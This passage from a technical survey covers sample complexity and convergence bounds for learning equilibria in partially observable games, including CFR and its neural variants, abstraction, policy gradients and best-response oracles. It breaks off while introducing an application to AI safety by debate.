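OMLE-Equilibrium uses both players' observations. A learner that controls only player one would normally see only that player's observations, and Liu and colleagues prove that this restriction can make learning exponentially slower.

In the hard game, chance starts play in the upper or lower half of a board. Player one always sees the exact position and at each step chooses between two squares, one dark and one exposed. Player two sees the position only on exposed squares. At the end, player two guesses the half, and player one earns 1 if the guess is wrong. Player one should therefore visit only dark squares, which guarantees an average of 1/2 per game.

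The game is difficult because player one can't tell which squares are dark. Only player two's observations depend on that. Suppose player two names the correct half after seeing any exposed square, and otherwise guesses "upper". Player one then earns a reward only in the lower half, and only if every choice was right. With 20 choices, player one has to find the one correct sequence among about a million.

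The regret relative to the equilibrium value is at least of order min(2ᴸ, k) after k episodes, where the numbers of states, actions, observations and steps are all at most proportional to L. This is true even though α = 1 and player one knows player two's strategy in advance. The only unknown is what player two sees on each square. This is consistent with the tabular bounds, because player one's number of information sets is also exponential in L.

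Replays remove the barrier. If both players reveal their observations and actions after each game, as StarCraft players can, player one learns which of the visited squares were exposed. Each pair contains one dark square, so player one can work out a safe route through the lower half from one replay there.

For this setting, Liu and colleagues give a variant called OMLE-Adversary. It picks the model with the highest equilibrium value among those that fit the data, and plays the strategy that guarantees the highest value in that model. Player one doesn't need to know the opponent's strategy, because that strategy's probabilities multiply the likelihood of every model by the same factor. Player one's regret relative to the equilibrium value has the same bound as in self-play, whatever the opponent does. Competing with a stronger benchmark, the best fixed strategy in hindsight, can take exponentially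 many episodes even when both players see the state.

Replays are also not enough if the state takes two steps to identify. Liu and colleagues construct another combination lock, in which one of player two's actions reveals at the next step whether player one's choices have been right so far. If player two never takes that action, replays contain nothing useful until the end of the game. In self-play, the learner could make player two take that action.

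*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) gives a √T regret bound over T episodes without replays, but under stronger assumptions. The learner's own observations over κ steps must reveal any relevant difference in the game's rules, including differences in what the opponent sees. This requirement excludes the game with dark and exposed squares. The opponent's strategy must also depend only on the learner's last m strategies and change smoothly with them.

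Arora's benchmark, policy regret, takes the opponent's reactions into account. A buyer who accepts every offer may teach the seller to raise the price. Ordinary regret would compare this buyer with others who face the same high prices, while policy regret uses the prices that each alternative strategy would have led to. The algorithm keeps one strategy for an epoch of up to 2, 4, 8 and so on episodes, after a few warm-up games in which the opponent can adjust. It ends an epoch early if the data contradict the model behind the strategy. With rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, an average policy regret of ε takes about

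H³βd/ε²

episodes, ignoring constants that depend on how revealing the observations are. Here β is again a likelihood tolerance and d is an eluder-type dimension. In the tabular case d contains the product of the two players' numbers of observations, raised to the power κ. With ten observations each and κ = 3, that factor alone is a million. Low policy regret means that the learner does well against this particular opponent, but its strategy may still be exploitable by others.

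### How small the hidden state really is

Liu and colleagues show that every extensive-form game with perfect recall, apart from some whose moves cannot be assigned to fixed time steps, is a weakly revealing game with α = 1. Their conversion uses the pair of the two players' current information sets as the hidden state. The players' joint observation is then identical to the state, so it reveals the state completely. But the number of states is the product XY, while the tabular bound depends on the sum XA + YB.

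For Kuhn poker, XY is 36. With S = O = 36, A = 4 and ε = 0.1, the formula for OMLE-Equilibrium gives about 2 × 10¹⁶ episodes, while the tabular formula gives 2,400. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this disadvantage and suggest that a sharper analysis might exploit the special structure of these games.

A bound is therefore useful only if the state is much smaller than the pair of histories, and full-scale poker has no obvious state that small. In Texas hold'em, a state that records both hands and the five shared cards has about 2.8 × 10¹² values, even if it leaves out the betting. A model with that many states would have more than 10²⁴ transition probabilities, far more than the roughly 10¹⁵ entries in a table for limit hold'em. In a debate, the running score would be a small state if the judge added up points for each message, but not if the judge considered how the arguments bear on one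 another.

OMLE-Equilibrium is also impossible to run on all but the smallest games. A player with two possible observations and two actions at each of ten steps has to choose an action for each of 2,046 observation sequences. The player therefore has 2²⁰⁴⁶, or about 10⁶¹⁶, deterministic strategies, and the matrix game has a row for each one. The learner would also have to search the whole set of models to compute each entry of the matrix.

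Sharing information between the players can reduce the computation. *On the Role of Information Structure in Reinforcement Learning* (Altabaa and Yang, 2024) describes an algorithm by X. Liu and K. Zhang that treats an approximation of what the players know in common as the state of an ordinary Markov game. Its running time and number of episodes are quasi-polynomial, meaning they grow faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential. A typical example, n^(log n), is about 5 × 10²⁰ for n = 1,000. The method suits players who regularly tell each other what they have seen, which opponents have little reason to do outside training.

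*Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) instead has players learn independently. It covers potential games, in which a single function tracks every player's incentive to deviate, and it assumes the players' dynamics are decoupled. Team games with a common reward are an important example, but zero-sum games are generally not potential games.

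### Larger classes of models

The bounds so far depend on the number of entries in the transition and observation tables. Qiu and colleagues replace the tables with an arbitrary class of candidate models and require only that the class contain the true model. Like other methods that use full models, theirs does not need completeness.

Their algorithm extends the posterior sampling of Xiong and colleagues from value functions to full models. Player one adopts the equilibrium strategy of one randomly drawn model, and an exploiter plays the best response to it according to a second. The learner runs this procedure once for each player. With N candidate models and rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, the average exploitability falls to ε, in expectation, after about

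dH log N/ε²

episodes. Here d measures how far a model that fits past data can still mispredict the value of new strategies. For weakly revealing games it is about H³O³A²S²/α². The number of episodes therefore grows as 1/α² instead of 1/α⁴, but it also contains the cube of the number of observations. If an unknown function recovers the state exactly from each observation, as in the photograph example, S and α drop out of d but O³ remains. With a million possible photographs, that factor is 10¹⁸.

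A more basic limitation of Qiu and colleagues' model is that both players see the same observations and each other's actions. The state is hidden from both, but neither has any private information, so the model does not cover poker. Because nothing is private, the learner has already seen everything a replay would show, so their version for an uncontrolled opponent does not need replays.

Another approach, the predictive state representation, avoids hidden states by describing the past by the probabilities it implies for a few future events, called core tests. In the machine example, suppose the chance of green at the next step is 0.35 after some sequence of colours. A sound machine shows green with probability 0.6 and a faulty one with probability 0.1, so the machine is equally likely to be sound or faulty. This determines the probability of every later sequence of colours. The chances of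 green and red at the next step are therefore a complete set of core tests, and the learner can estimate them without deciding what the hidden states are.

The number of core tests needed is the rank of a matrix with a row for every history and a column for every future. Each entry is the probability of the observations in that history and future, given that the players take the actions listed in them. Because the actions are given, the matrix does not depend on anyone's strategy, unlike the value of an information set. Its rank is at most the number of hidden states, and *Partially Observable RL with B-Stability* (2022) notes that the rank can be much smaller than the number of core tests in use.

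Altabaa and Yang extend these representations to games in which observations and actions can come in any order. They draw a graph of which events directly affect others, remove the arrows that lead into the players' actions, and look for the smallest set of past events that separates past observations from future ones. The rank is at most the number of values this set can take. In a partially observable Markov game, the set is the hidden state. If each observation depended only on the last two moves, the set would consist of those moves, however long the game. Their algorithm learns an approximate equilibrium in a number of episodes that depends on the size of this set. The algorithm also requires a condition, similar to weak revealing, that prevents small errors in the core tests from growing into large errors about the rest of the game.

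*PAC Reinforcement Learning for Predictive State Representations* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2022) gives a bound for a single player that depends on the complexity of the model class, with no explicit polynomial dependence on the number of states or observations. This is closer to what a game with text observations would require. A similar bound might hold in self-play, where one learner sees both players' observations and chooses both players' actions, but the learner would still have to compute an equilibrium of each model it considered.

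## Merging information sets, regression and neural self-play

Programs that play large games well rarely use algorithms whose bounds are stated in terms of features or hidden states. Most start from a tabular method and replace the table with something smaller, such as groups of similar information sets, a regression formula or a neural network. Several of these methods have convergence theorems, but the guarantees still depend on the number of information sets, usually because errors at separate information sets add up.

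### Abstraction

Abstraction gives similar information sets one shared strategy. For example, a poker program might put all hands of about the same strength into one bucket and play them the same way. Abstraction is the simplest kind of function approximation, with one feature per bucket that equals 1 for the information sets in the bucket and 0 for all others. In *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, Brown, Lerer and colleagues (2018) report that for at least six years every competitive program in the Annual Computer Poker Competition had used tabular CFR, and that programs for very large games typically ran it on an abstraction.

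Merging poker hands that differ only by a relabelling of the suits loses nothing, but coarser abstractions introduce errors. Christian Kroer and Tuomas Sandholm published bounds on these errors in 2014. In the simplest case, the merged information sets differ only in their payoffs, and changing each payoff by at most δ would make them exactly equivalent. Such a change alters the value V(μ, ν) of any pair of strategies by at most δ. An equilibrium of the altered game has zero exploitability in that game, and restoring the original payoffs changes each player's best-response value by at most δ. The equilibrium's exploitability in the original game is therefore at most 2δ, however many information sets the game has.

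Abstraction can also change what the players know, which can do much more harm. Kevin Waugh and others showed in 2009 that a finer abstraction can produce a more exploitable strategy. For example, suppose both players see a card that is red or blue with equal probability. Player one then hides a coin in the left or right hand, and player two guesses which hand. Player one earns 1 if the guess is wrong, plus a bonus of 0.01 for choosing left after red or right after blue.

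If the abstraction hides the card from both players, player one's equilibrium strategy is to choose each hand half the time. This is also optimal in the full game, where it guarantees 0.505. A finer abstraction shows the card to player one but not to player two. Player one's only equilibrium strategy is then to collect the bonus every time, by choosing left after red and right after blue. In the full game, player two sees the card too and always guesses correctly, which leaves player one with 0.01.

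The finer strategy is optimal only against an opponent who knows less than the real one. If the abstraction left player two's information intact, solving it would give player one the best guarantee of any strategy it allows. Refining player one's side could then only add strategies, so it could not worsen that guarantee. But player two's table would be as large as it was before abstraction.

### When forgetting is safe

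Merging information sets often makes players forget something. In die-roll poker, each player rolls a private die in each of two betting rounds, and the higher total wins. In the second round, a player who rolled 1 and then 5 has the same total as one who rolled 4 and then 2. If we merge these two cases, the game lacks perfect recall, because the player could tell them apart in the first round. The usual guarantee for CFR then does not apply, even though the merge seems safe because the totals are equal.

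Lanctot, Gibson and colleagues (2012), in *No-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Recall*, found conditions under which CFR still works. For any two information sets that the abstraction merges, there must be a one-to-one match between the ways the game can continue to its end, such that:

1. The payoffs of matched endings are proportional.
2. Their chance probabilities are proportional.
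3. The opponent cannot tell matched endings apart at any point in the merged game.
4. The player cannot tell them apart from the merged information set onwards.

Die-roll poker satisfies all four conditions, and merging reduces its table from 2,610 entries to 860. If payoffs and probabilities are equal, not just proportional, the number of merged information sets replaces X in the regret bound for the full game.

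Lanctot and colleagues also allow the payoffs to differ by a small error. Their bound on average regret then gains a term equal to the sum of the errors over all the original information sets. If the error is δ at each of the X sets, this term is Xδ, whereas the argument from altered payoffs gave 2δ. In experiments on die-roll poker with a small bonus added to some payoffs, the sum appeared to be a very loose bound.

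The safe abstractions do not always save much memory. In phantom tic-tac-toe, forgetting the order of one's failed attempts to mark a square within a turn satisfies the conditions but removes only 20% of the table. Forgetting the order of one's successful moves removes 87% but violates the third condition, and the players' average regret in the full game no longer approached zero, although it increased only slightly. In a version of liar's dice, remembering only the last eight bids saved 85% of the memory with very little loss in performance.

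Violating the third condition can also make CFR fail. Lanctot and colleagues constructed a small game in which CFR settles on fixed strategies after two iterations and player one's average regret never shrinks.

### Abstraction in 2026

Deciding which hands are similar used to require expert knowledge or a neural network trained on billions of samples. In *Effective, Efficient, and General Information Abstraction for Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games*, Li and Huang (2026) instead run as few as ten iterations of CFR on the full game and record each hand's expected payoff at every decision point. They then put hands with similar records into the same bucket and solve the smaller game. Ten iterations are far too few to find an equilibrium, but they rank the hands almost as 50,000 iterations do, with a rank correlation above 0.996.

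Li and Huang tested the method on three games with two variants of CFR. The first game is the last betting round of no-limit hold'em, with 1,081 possible hands. In the second, hands compete on two boards, each worth half the pot, and in the third the payoffs are random. The standard alternative groups hands by equity, the probability of winning against a random hand. The table shows the exploitability with 200 buckets for one of the variants. Its figures are twice the published ones, which average the two players' possible gains instead of adding them.

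| Game | Equity | 10 iterations | 500 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-limit hold'em, last round | 0.0038 | 0.0040 | 0.0029 |
| Two boards | 0.0036 | 0.0007 | 0.0005 |
| Random payoffs | 0.0337 | 0.0058 | 0.0057 |

In ordinary hold'em, equity already captures most of what matters, so the gain is modest. Equity does not account for the value of keeping cards from the opponent. With three hearts on the board, a player who holds the ace of hearts knows nobody else can have the best flush, and can bluff more often. In all three games, every method became less exploitable as the number of buckets rose from 20 to 50 to 200, so the problem that Waugh and others found did not appear.

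The method needs enough memory for the full game and a list of all possible private hands that doesn't change during play. Li and Huang note that these requirements rule out dark chess and full no-limit hold'em. The method therefore only makes it easier to solve games that were already manageable.

### Counterfactual regret minimisation

CFR runs a separate small learner at each information set. In every iteration, it computes each action's regret, which is the counterfactual value of the action minus that of the current strategy. It adds up the regrets over all iterations and then plays each action with a probability proportional to its total, counting negative totals as zero. Suppose player one in Kuhn poker faces a bet with the queen and calls half the time, while player two always bluffs with the jack. Calling has a counterfactual value of 0 and folding −1/3, so the current strategy is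 worth −1/6. The regrets are 1/6 for calling and −1/6 for folding, and in the next iteration player one always calls. If player two then stops bluffing, the total for folding rises by 1/6 in each iteration. After two such iterations both totals are 1/6, and player one goes back to calling half the time.

The standard proof bounds a player's regret over the whole game by the sum of the positive regrets at all information sets. If payoffs span a range Δ, each information set contributes at most Δ√(AT) after T iterations, so the average regret is at most

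XΔ√(A/T).

Here T counts iterations that sweep the whole tree, not episodes. For Kuhn poker, this bound and its counterpart for player two guarantee an exploitability of 0.01 chips only after about 46 million iterations, although 930 were enough in the simulation mentioned earlier.

### Predicting regrets from features

Tabular CFR stores a running total of regret for each information set and action. In 2015, Waugh and others proposed regression CFR, which predicts these totals from features of the information set instead of storing them. The player then chooses actions in proportion to their positive predicted regrets. According to Brown and colleagues, the original version used hand-crafted features and full sweeps of the game tree, and was tested only on toy games.

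D'Orazio and colleagues tightened the theory. If rewards lie between −U and U, the average regret after T iterations is at most

Σ √( 4U²(A − 1)/T + 2U·E(x)/T² ),

where the sum runs over the player's information sets x. E(x) is twice the total absolute error in the positive regrets at x, added up over all iterations.

The limit of the bound depends on how fast the errors grow. If the predicted totals are always off by a fixed amount, E(x) grows in proportion to T, and the bound still shrinks to zero. But a model with limited capacity is more likely to make a fixed error δ in the average regret per iteration. The error in the totals then grows with every iteration, E(x) is about δT², and each information set contributes √(2Uδ) however long the algorithm runs, so the bound approaches X√(2Uδ).

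Leduc poker has 468 information sets per player. With payoffs between −1 and 1, δ would have to be below about 6 × 10⁻⁹ for this limit to guarantee an exploitability of 0.1. This is partly because the bound scales with the square root of the error, so halving the bound requires errors four times smaller.

D'Orazio and colleagues tested linear regression in Leduc and in two versions of the bidding card game goofspiel, with 2,124 and 3,608 information sets. They divided the information sets at random into ten groups, repeated this up to about 120 times, and used membership in each group as a feature. More divisions gave smaller prediction errors and lower exploitability after 100,000 iterations, as the theory predicts.

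They also compared two ways of turning predicted regrets into a strategy: playing in proportion to the positive regrets, and softmax, which makes probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the regrets. The first worked better when the predictions were accurate. With moderate errors, softmax did better in Leduc (30 or 40 divisions) and in the larger version of goofspiel (60 or 90), but not in the smaller one. The bound for softmax depends on errors in the resulting probabilities, so a large error in the regrets has little effect on the bound if it barely changes the strategy.

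These experiments isolate the effect of approximation error but do not show that a few features can replace a large table. Forty divisions give 400 features for each action, almost as many as each player's 468 information sets in Leduc. The algorithm also computed exact regrets at every information set in every iteration and kept the average strategy in a table.

### Deep CFR

Deep CFR, by Brown and colleagues, uses neural networks and avoids sweeping the full game tree. In each iteration it goes through the game K times for each player, trying every action at that player's decisions and sampling one action at chance events and the opponent's decisions. It stores the resulting regrets in a large memory and trains a network from scratch to predict their average at any information set. A second network, trained on stored strategies, approximates the average strategy.

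Trying all of the player's own actions keeps the regression targets on the scale of the payoffs, but it requires more than outcome feedback. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) points out that the method relies on a perfect simulator. Brown and colleagues note that trying every action may be impractical when there are very many, as in any game played in text.

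Their theorem covers a player with X information sets and at most A actions at each. Let ε_L be an upper bound on how far the network's mean squared error on the stored samples exceeds the lowest error that any function could achieve. If the memory is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − ρ the player's total regret after T iterations is at most

(1 + √2/√(ρK)) ΔX√A√T + 4TX√(AΔε_L).

The first term goes to zero when divided by T, so the average regret is eventually at most 4X√(AΔε_L). As in regression CFR, this limit is the number of information sets multiplied by a square root of the error.

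Brown and colleagues measured exploitability in flop hold'em, a shortened form of limit hold'em with more than 10⁹ information sets. Suppose each player has half of them and three actions, and payoffs have a range of 1. For the limit to guarantee an exploitability of 0.1, ε_L would have to be below about 2 × 10⁻²². With ε_L = 0.01, the bound on average regret is about 350 million, although average regret cannot exceed 1. The first term would also require about 3 × 10²⁰ iterations, while the experiments used hundreds.

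In practice, Deep CFR did well with a network of only 98,948 parameters. Its exploitability in flop hold'em fell to 37 thousandths of a big blind (a forced bet) per game, compared with 47 for neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), the leading earlier method with neural networks. An abstraction with 3.6 million buckets did about as well as Deep CFR but took longer to converge.

The experiments fit the form of the bound better than its size. Using fewer traversals per iteration slowed learning but led to the same final exploitability. When the network was trained for fewer steps, learning was as fast but final exploitability was higher, as one would expect if the bound's second term limits how low exploitability can go.

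The factor X comes from adding up the regrets of all information sets as if a player could reach all of them in one game, but the probabilities of reaching the information sets at any one step add up to at most 1. If the average regret at every information set were at most r, relative to how often chance and the opponent lead there, the average regret over the whole game would be at most Hr, whatever the value of X. Training does not guarantee such a bound at every information set because it controls only the average error on the stored samples. The network may be badly wrong in a rarely visited part of the tree, and a best response may lead there.

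### Noise and averaging

To learn from single games without a simulator, neural CFR has to estimate the value of actions that nobody tried. DREAM, which Eric Steinberger, Adam Lerer and Noam Brown introduced in 2020, reduces the variance of these estimates by subtracting a learned prediction, or baseline, from the payoff. Suppose an action has probability 0.1 and earns 0.9. The plain estimate divides the payoff by the probability, so it is 9 when the player chooses the action and 0 otherwise, with a variance of 7.29. With a baseline of 0.8, the estimate is 0.8 + (0.9 − 0.8)/0.1 = 1.8 when the player chooses the action and 0.8 otherwise. The average is still 0.9, but the variance is only 0.09.

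DREAM still divides by the probability of the player's earlier moves, so its estimates can be huge when the baseline is wrong. ESCHER greatly reduces the variance by sampling the player's own moves from a fixed, uniformly random strategy. But Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that random play seldom reaches the situations that matter between good players.

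*Model-Free Neural Counterfactual Regret Minimization with Bootstrap Learning* (Liu, Li and Togelius, 2020) instead replaces the running totals with recursively defined values that do not accumulate. This gives the network less noisy targets. The method was competitive with other neural versions of CFR and needed much less training.

All these methods also need the average strategy, and a network trained to imitate it adds its own error. Steinberger (2019), in *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, instead stores the network from every iteration and plays a randomly chosen one in each game, which gives the correct average. This version was less exploitable than Deep CFR in poker, but storing every network takes a lot of space in a long run.

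### Policy gradients

Policy-gradient methods adjust a strategy towards higher payoffs. They need only ordinary games and use the current strategy. The standard example, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also limits how far the strategy can move in one update. In games with hidden information, this simple self-play can cycle between strategies. If one player favours rock, the other moves towards paper, the first then moves towards scissors, and so on.

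A penalty for straying from a reference strategy can stop the cycling. Magnetic mirror descent (MMD), which Samuel Sokota and others introduced in 2023, chooses the next strategy at each information set by maximising

Σ π(a) q(a) − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, πₜ).

Here q(a) is the value of action a, πₜ is the current strategy, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. The first penalty keeps the strategy close to a reference ρ, such as uniform play, and the second limits the size of the step. MMD performs well in experiments, but Kalogiannis and Farina note that it has no convergence guarantee in extensive-form games.

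In their 2024 paper on policy gradients, Liu and colleagues proved the first such guarantee for learning from single games. Their algorithm, QFR, uses the counterfactual value multiplied by μ(x), the probability that the player's own moves lead to x. The learner can estimate this product directly from the payoff, without dividing by μ(x). If μ(x) is one in a million, then in one game in a million the target is 1 or −1, instead of a million or minus a million. The learner still divides by the probability of the chosen action, but enforced exploration keeps that probability from becoming too small. However, rarely visited information sets have little influence, and the learner improves slowly at them. To compensate, the theorem uses learning rates that increase with depth, so that early decisions change more slowly than the later decisions that depend on them.

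After T games, at least one of the strategies is within about T^(−1/4) of an equilibrium of the game with the penalty included, so halving this distance takes 16 times as many games. That equilibrium is slightly exploitable in the original game, by an amount proportional to the penalty. The theorem does not identify which of the T strategies this is. Liu and colleagues suggest finding it by regularly computing the exploitability, which is possible only in fairly small games. Their bound also contains constants that depend on the game and, according to Kalogiannis and Farina, may not be polynomial in the game's size.

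Kalogiannis and Farina proved the stronger result that the last strategy converges. A player's expected payoff is linear in the path probabilities but not in the probabilities of single actions, so a gradient method might get stuck. Suppose a player makes two choices in a row, goes right with probabilities x and y, and earns 1 only by going right both times. The expected payoff is xy. At x = y = 0 the gradient is zero because changing only one of the choices doesn't raise the payoff, even though the best possible payoff is 1.

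Exploration fixes this, because increasing y always helps if x is always at least 0.1. Kalogiannis and Farina have each player, with probability γ, pick one of their own information sets uniformly at random and make the moves that lead there. The player's own moves then contribute a factor of at least γ/X to the probability of reaching each of their information sets. With this exploration and a suitable penalty, a strategy that no small change improves is optimal against the current opponent. Alternating updates, with one player learning faster than the other, then lead to an approximate equilibrium.

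With payoffs between 0 and 1, the number of updates and the number of games per update are both polynomial in 1/ε, 1/γ, the numbers of actions and 2ᴰ, where D is the depth of the tree. The factor 2ᴰ is polynomial in the size of the tree, because a tree of depth D typically has at least 2ᴰ positions. But for a debate of 600 tokens, where D = 600, the factor would be about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰.

Both theorems are about tabular strategies. QFR keeps separate probabilities for each information set. One version of Kalogiannis and Farina's method uses a softmax, as neural networks do, but with a separate parameter for each action at each information set. They regard this as a step towards guarantees for neural networks. Earlier, *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Sequential Adversarial Games by Exploitability Descent* (2019) showed that policy gradients converge if the opponent always plays a best response.

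### A test with exact exploitability

Most experiments have measured exploitability only in games as small as Leduc, where learning means finding precise probabilities for a few hundred recurring situations. In a large game, a learner has to play well in situations it has never seen. Rudolph and colleagues therefore wrote fast programs that compute exact exploitability in five larger games: liar's dice and two versions each of phantom tic-tac-toe and dark hex, in which players try to connect opposite edges of a board without seeing each other's moves. The games have between 6 and 27 million information sets and up to 29 billion positions. Computing a strategy's exploitability takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds.

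They compared three generic policy-gradient methods (PPO, MMD and phasic policy gradient, a relative of PPO) with four methods designed for games: NFSP, ESCHER, PSRO and R-NaD. PSRO builds a population of best responses, and R-NaD is the method behind DeepNash, a Stratego program from 2022. For each method in each game, they tried 50 settings with three random seeds each, then reran the best five with ten new seeds. The 7,000 runs, of 10 million steps each, took more than 345,000 hours of processor time.

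The three generic methods had the lowest exploitability, with little difference between them. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. PSRO did poorly except for some runs in one version of dark hex, and ESCHER was not competitive in any game. ESCHER had the lowest variance in the earlier comparison, so its poor results here suggest that removing noise is not enough if the learner collects data from random play.

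Rudolph and colleagues had predicted that the generic methods would do well, so their tuning of the other methods matters. Every method got the same number of trials and the same network. But the generic methods started with a randomness bonus setting from the original MMD study, which had used two of the same games, while the other methods mostly started from the defaults in existing code. Rudolph and colleagues do not claim to have settled the question. The comparison included only the original versions of NFSP and PSRO, four of the five games are similar, and preliminary runs suggested that all the methods would keep improving after 10 million steps.

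The results are still good evidence that networks generalise across information sets. Two of the games have more than 20 million information sets, so a run of 10 million steps visits fewer than half of them. But the games have at most a few dozen legal moves at a time, and the experiments do not show how the number of steps needed grows with the size of the game.

### Results against people and trained attackers

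Computing exploitability exactly requires a best response, and finding one usually means searching the whole game tree. This is impossible for Stratego or no-limit hold'em, so researchers rely on matches, which give a lower bound. If an opponent wins w points per game on average, playing both sides equally often, the exploitability is at least 2w, because a best response would do at least as well on each side. In limit hold'em, for example, Deep CFR lost 11 thousandths of a big blind per game to a program that used 330 million buckets, so its exploitability was at least about 22 thousandths, and possibly much more.

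A program's victory gives no useful lower bound on its exploitability. In the match described earlier between the Stratego program Ataraxos and a leading human player, for example, the human averaged −0.7 per game, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1. The lower bound is then −1.4, which is useless because exploitability is never negative. The same applies to the matches in which Libratus, a program that combined tabular CFR with abstraction, and later ReBeL beat professionals at no-limit hold'em. These results show that the programs play better than their human opponents, but not how close the programs are to an equilibrium.

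Another problem with matches between programs is that strength need not be transitive. A program can beat all its rivals and still lose to a weaker one with an unusual style, as rock beats scissors but loses to paper. In the five games that Rudolph and colleagues studied, the ranking from direct matches was similar to the ranking by exploitability, but nobody can check whether this holds in Stratego.

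A more demanding test is to freeze the program's strategy and train an attacker against it. The frozen program becomes part of the environment, so the attacker faces a single-player learning problem and can look for weaknesses that people would never try to exploit. The attacker's average winnings are again a lower bound on what a best response would win. If the attacker wins nothing, either the program has no serious weakness or the attacker failed to find one. Suppose a program plays perfectly except after one sequence of opposing moves out of a trillion, when it makes a losing move. It could beat every human and trained attacker, but a best response would play that sequence and win every game.

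## Bounds that rely on a best-response oracle

Training an attacker against a frozen program is an attempt to compute a best response. A best-response oracle is a hypothetical subroutine that always succeeds at this, returning the best reply to any opponent strategy. It lets theorists study how many replies a learner needs to reach an equilibrium, separately from how hard each reply is to find. The analysis needs no game tree or features, only an N × N table of payoffs between 0 and 1, where N is the number of moves available to each player.

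### What the logarithm hides

The standard algorithm for such a table, multiplicative weights, keeps a weight for each of the N moves. After each round it multiplies each weight by an exponential of what that move would have earned, and it plays moves in proportion to their weights. Its regret over T rounds is of order √(T ln N). Ignoring constants, two players who both use it reach exploitability ε after about 4 ln N/ε² rounds. If a move is a message of 100 tokens, N is about 10⁴⁷⁰ but ln N is only about 1,080, so reaching ε = 0.1 takes about 430,000 rounds. For texts of n binary symbols, N = 2ⁿ and ln N is about 0.7n, so doubling the length only doubles the number of rounds.

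This works only if each player sends one message or a short description determines the whole strategy. Otherwise, a strategy for a debate must specify a message for every possible transcript, and ln N grows in proportion to the number of information sets, as with the pure strategies counted earlier. If a strategy is instead a 1,000-token prompt for a fixed language model, ln N is about 10,800 and the formula gives 4.3 million rounds, but the resulting equilibrium is only among strategies that such prompts can produce.

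After every round, multiplicative weights also requires finding what each of the N moves would have earned and updating all N weights. Neither is possible with 10⁴⁷⁰ messages. A best-response oracle might replace this work.

### The limits of an exact oracle

Hazan and Koren (2015), in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, proved that an exact best-response oracle does not help enough in general. Their learner can call one subroutine that returns the payoff of a single pair of moves, and another that takes a list of opponent moves with their probabilities and returns a best reply to that mixture. Each call takes one unit of time, however hard the search is, but the learner also spends time writing down the moves on the list.

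They measure the total running time until the average regret falls below a target, not the number of rounds or samples. Getting the average regret below 1/2 takes time of order √N. Estimating the value of a zero-sum game to within 1/4 also takes about √N, up to logarithmic factors. They also give an algorithm that finds an equilibrium to within ε in time of about √N/ε². Without the best-response oracle, the time is proportional to N, so for N = 10⁴⁷⁰ the oracle reduces the time from order 10⁴⁷⁰ to order 10²³⁵.

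A small version of the hard example has 16 moves in four blocks (1–4, 5–8, 9–12 and 13–16). Each block contains one randomly chosen good move, say 3, 6, 12 and 13. The learner wins a round only if both players choose good moves and the learner's number is at least as high as the opponent's. The opponent plays 3, 6, 12 and 13 in that order, so always playing 13 would win every round.

After the first round, the learner asks for the best reply to 3. All four good moves tie as best replies, so the oracle may return 3, which loses to 6 in the next round. It may then return 6, which loses to 12. For any list of moves, some move on the list is already a best reply, so the oracle never has to return a new one. The learner has to search the later blocks itself, and each block contains √N moves.

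A learner that controls both players can face the same difficulty as one playing against that scripted opponent. In Hazan and Koren's other construction, each move is a binary string with a height, and two strings are neighbours if they differ in one digit. Every string except the highest, the peak, has a higher neighbour. The player with the higher string wins, and if both choose the peak, the payoff is 1/4 or 3/4, depending on whether the peak's height is even or odd. A higher neighbour is a best response, so each oracle call may climb only one step. David Aldous and later Scott Aaronson had shown that, for some assignments of heights, finding out whether the peak's height is even or odd takes about √N evaluations.

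### Adding noise to the oracle

A perturbed oracle adds a random number to every move's total payoff before it picks the move with the highest total. A learner that plays the oracle's answer each round is using follow-the-perturbed-leader, which James Hannan proposed in 1957 and Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala popularised in 2005.

Suppose three moves would have earned 5, 4 and 2 points so far. With a learning rate of η = 0.5, the scaled totals are 2.5, 2 and 1. If the learner adds the random numbers 0.3, 1.2 and 0.1, the sums are 2.8, 3.2 and 1.1, so it plays the second move. When the random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, the probability of each move is proportional to the exponential of its scaled total, which gives 55%, 33% and 12%. Multiplicative weights would use the same probabilities, but this learner does not have to store any weights.

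Suppose the first move would have earned 0 in this round and the other two 1 each. The totals become 5, 5 and 3, and the probabilities change to 42%, 42% and 16%. Without noise, the learner would have played the first move with certainty, and an opponent who can predict the leading move can beat the learner every time.

The regret has two sources. The noise sometimes makes the learner choose a worse move, which adds about (ln N)/η to the regret over the whole run, because the largest of N Gumbel numbers is about ln N on average. The learner also reacts to each round only after it is over, which adds at most about 2η per round. With η near √(ln N/T), both totals are of order √(T ln N).

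Noise also solves the example with hidden good moves. After the opponent plays 3, all four good moves have the same total, so with noise too small to outweigh a win, the oracle picks one of them at random, probably from a later block. With a million blocks, an exact oracle can make the learner lose every round, while the perturbed oracle loses only about 14 rounds on average. The learner's procedure is the same in both cases, so the improvement comes entirely from the oracle, which now has to compare moves that neither player has tried.

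In general, the perturbation needs a separate random number for each of the N moves. Hazan and Koren point out that the original method needs only d random numbers when the payoffs are linear in a small number d of features. For example, to choose a route through a city, one can add a random delay to each street instead of each route. This makes the perturbed oracle more plausible, but it again requires a good representation.

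### An application to AI debate

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to debate in *AI safety by debate via regret minimization*. They treat sentences as the N = 2ⁿ moves of a repeated game and model a powerful AI system as the oracle. With one perturbed oracle call per round, follow-the-perturbed-leader has expected ordinary (external) regret of order √(T ln N). They describe Hazan and Koren's result as a √N bound on regret, but it is a bound on running time.

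Their main theorem also covers internal regret,

max over i and k of Σ xₜ(i) [payoff of k in round t − payoff of i in round t],

where xₜ(i) is the probability of playing i in round t. This is what the player would have gained by playing k every time it played i. A debater may have a good record overall but lose whenever it opens with a statistic. Internal regret includes what it could have gained by opening with a quotation on those occasions.

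The algorithm learns which replacement rules would have helped. A rule has the form "play k instead of i" or "always play k". In each round:

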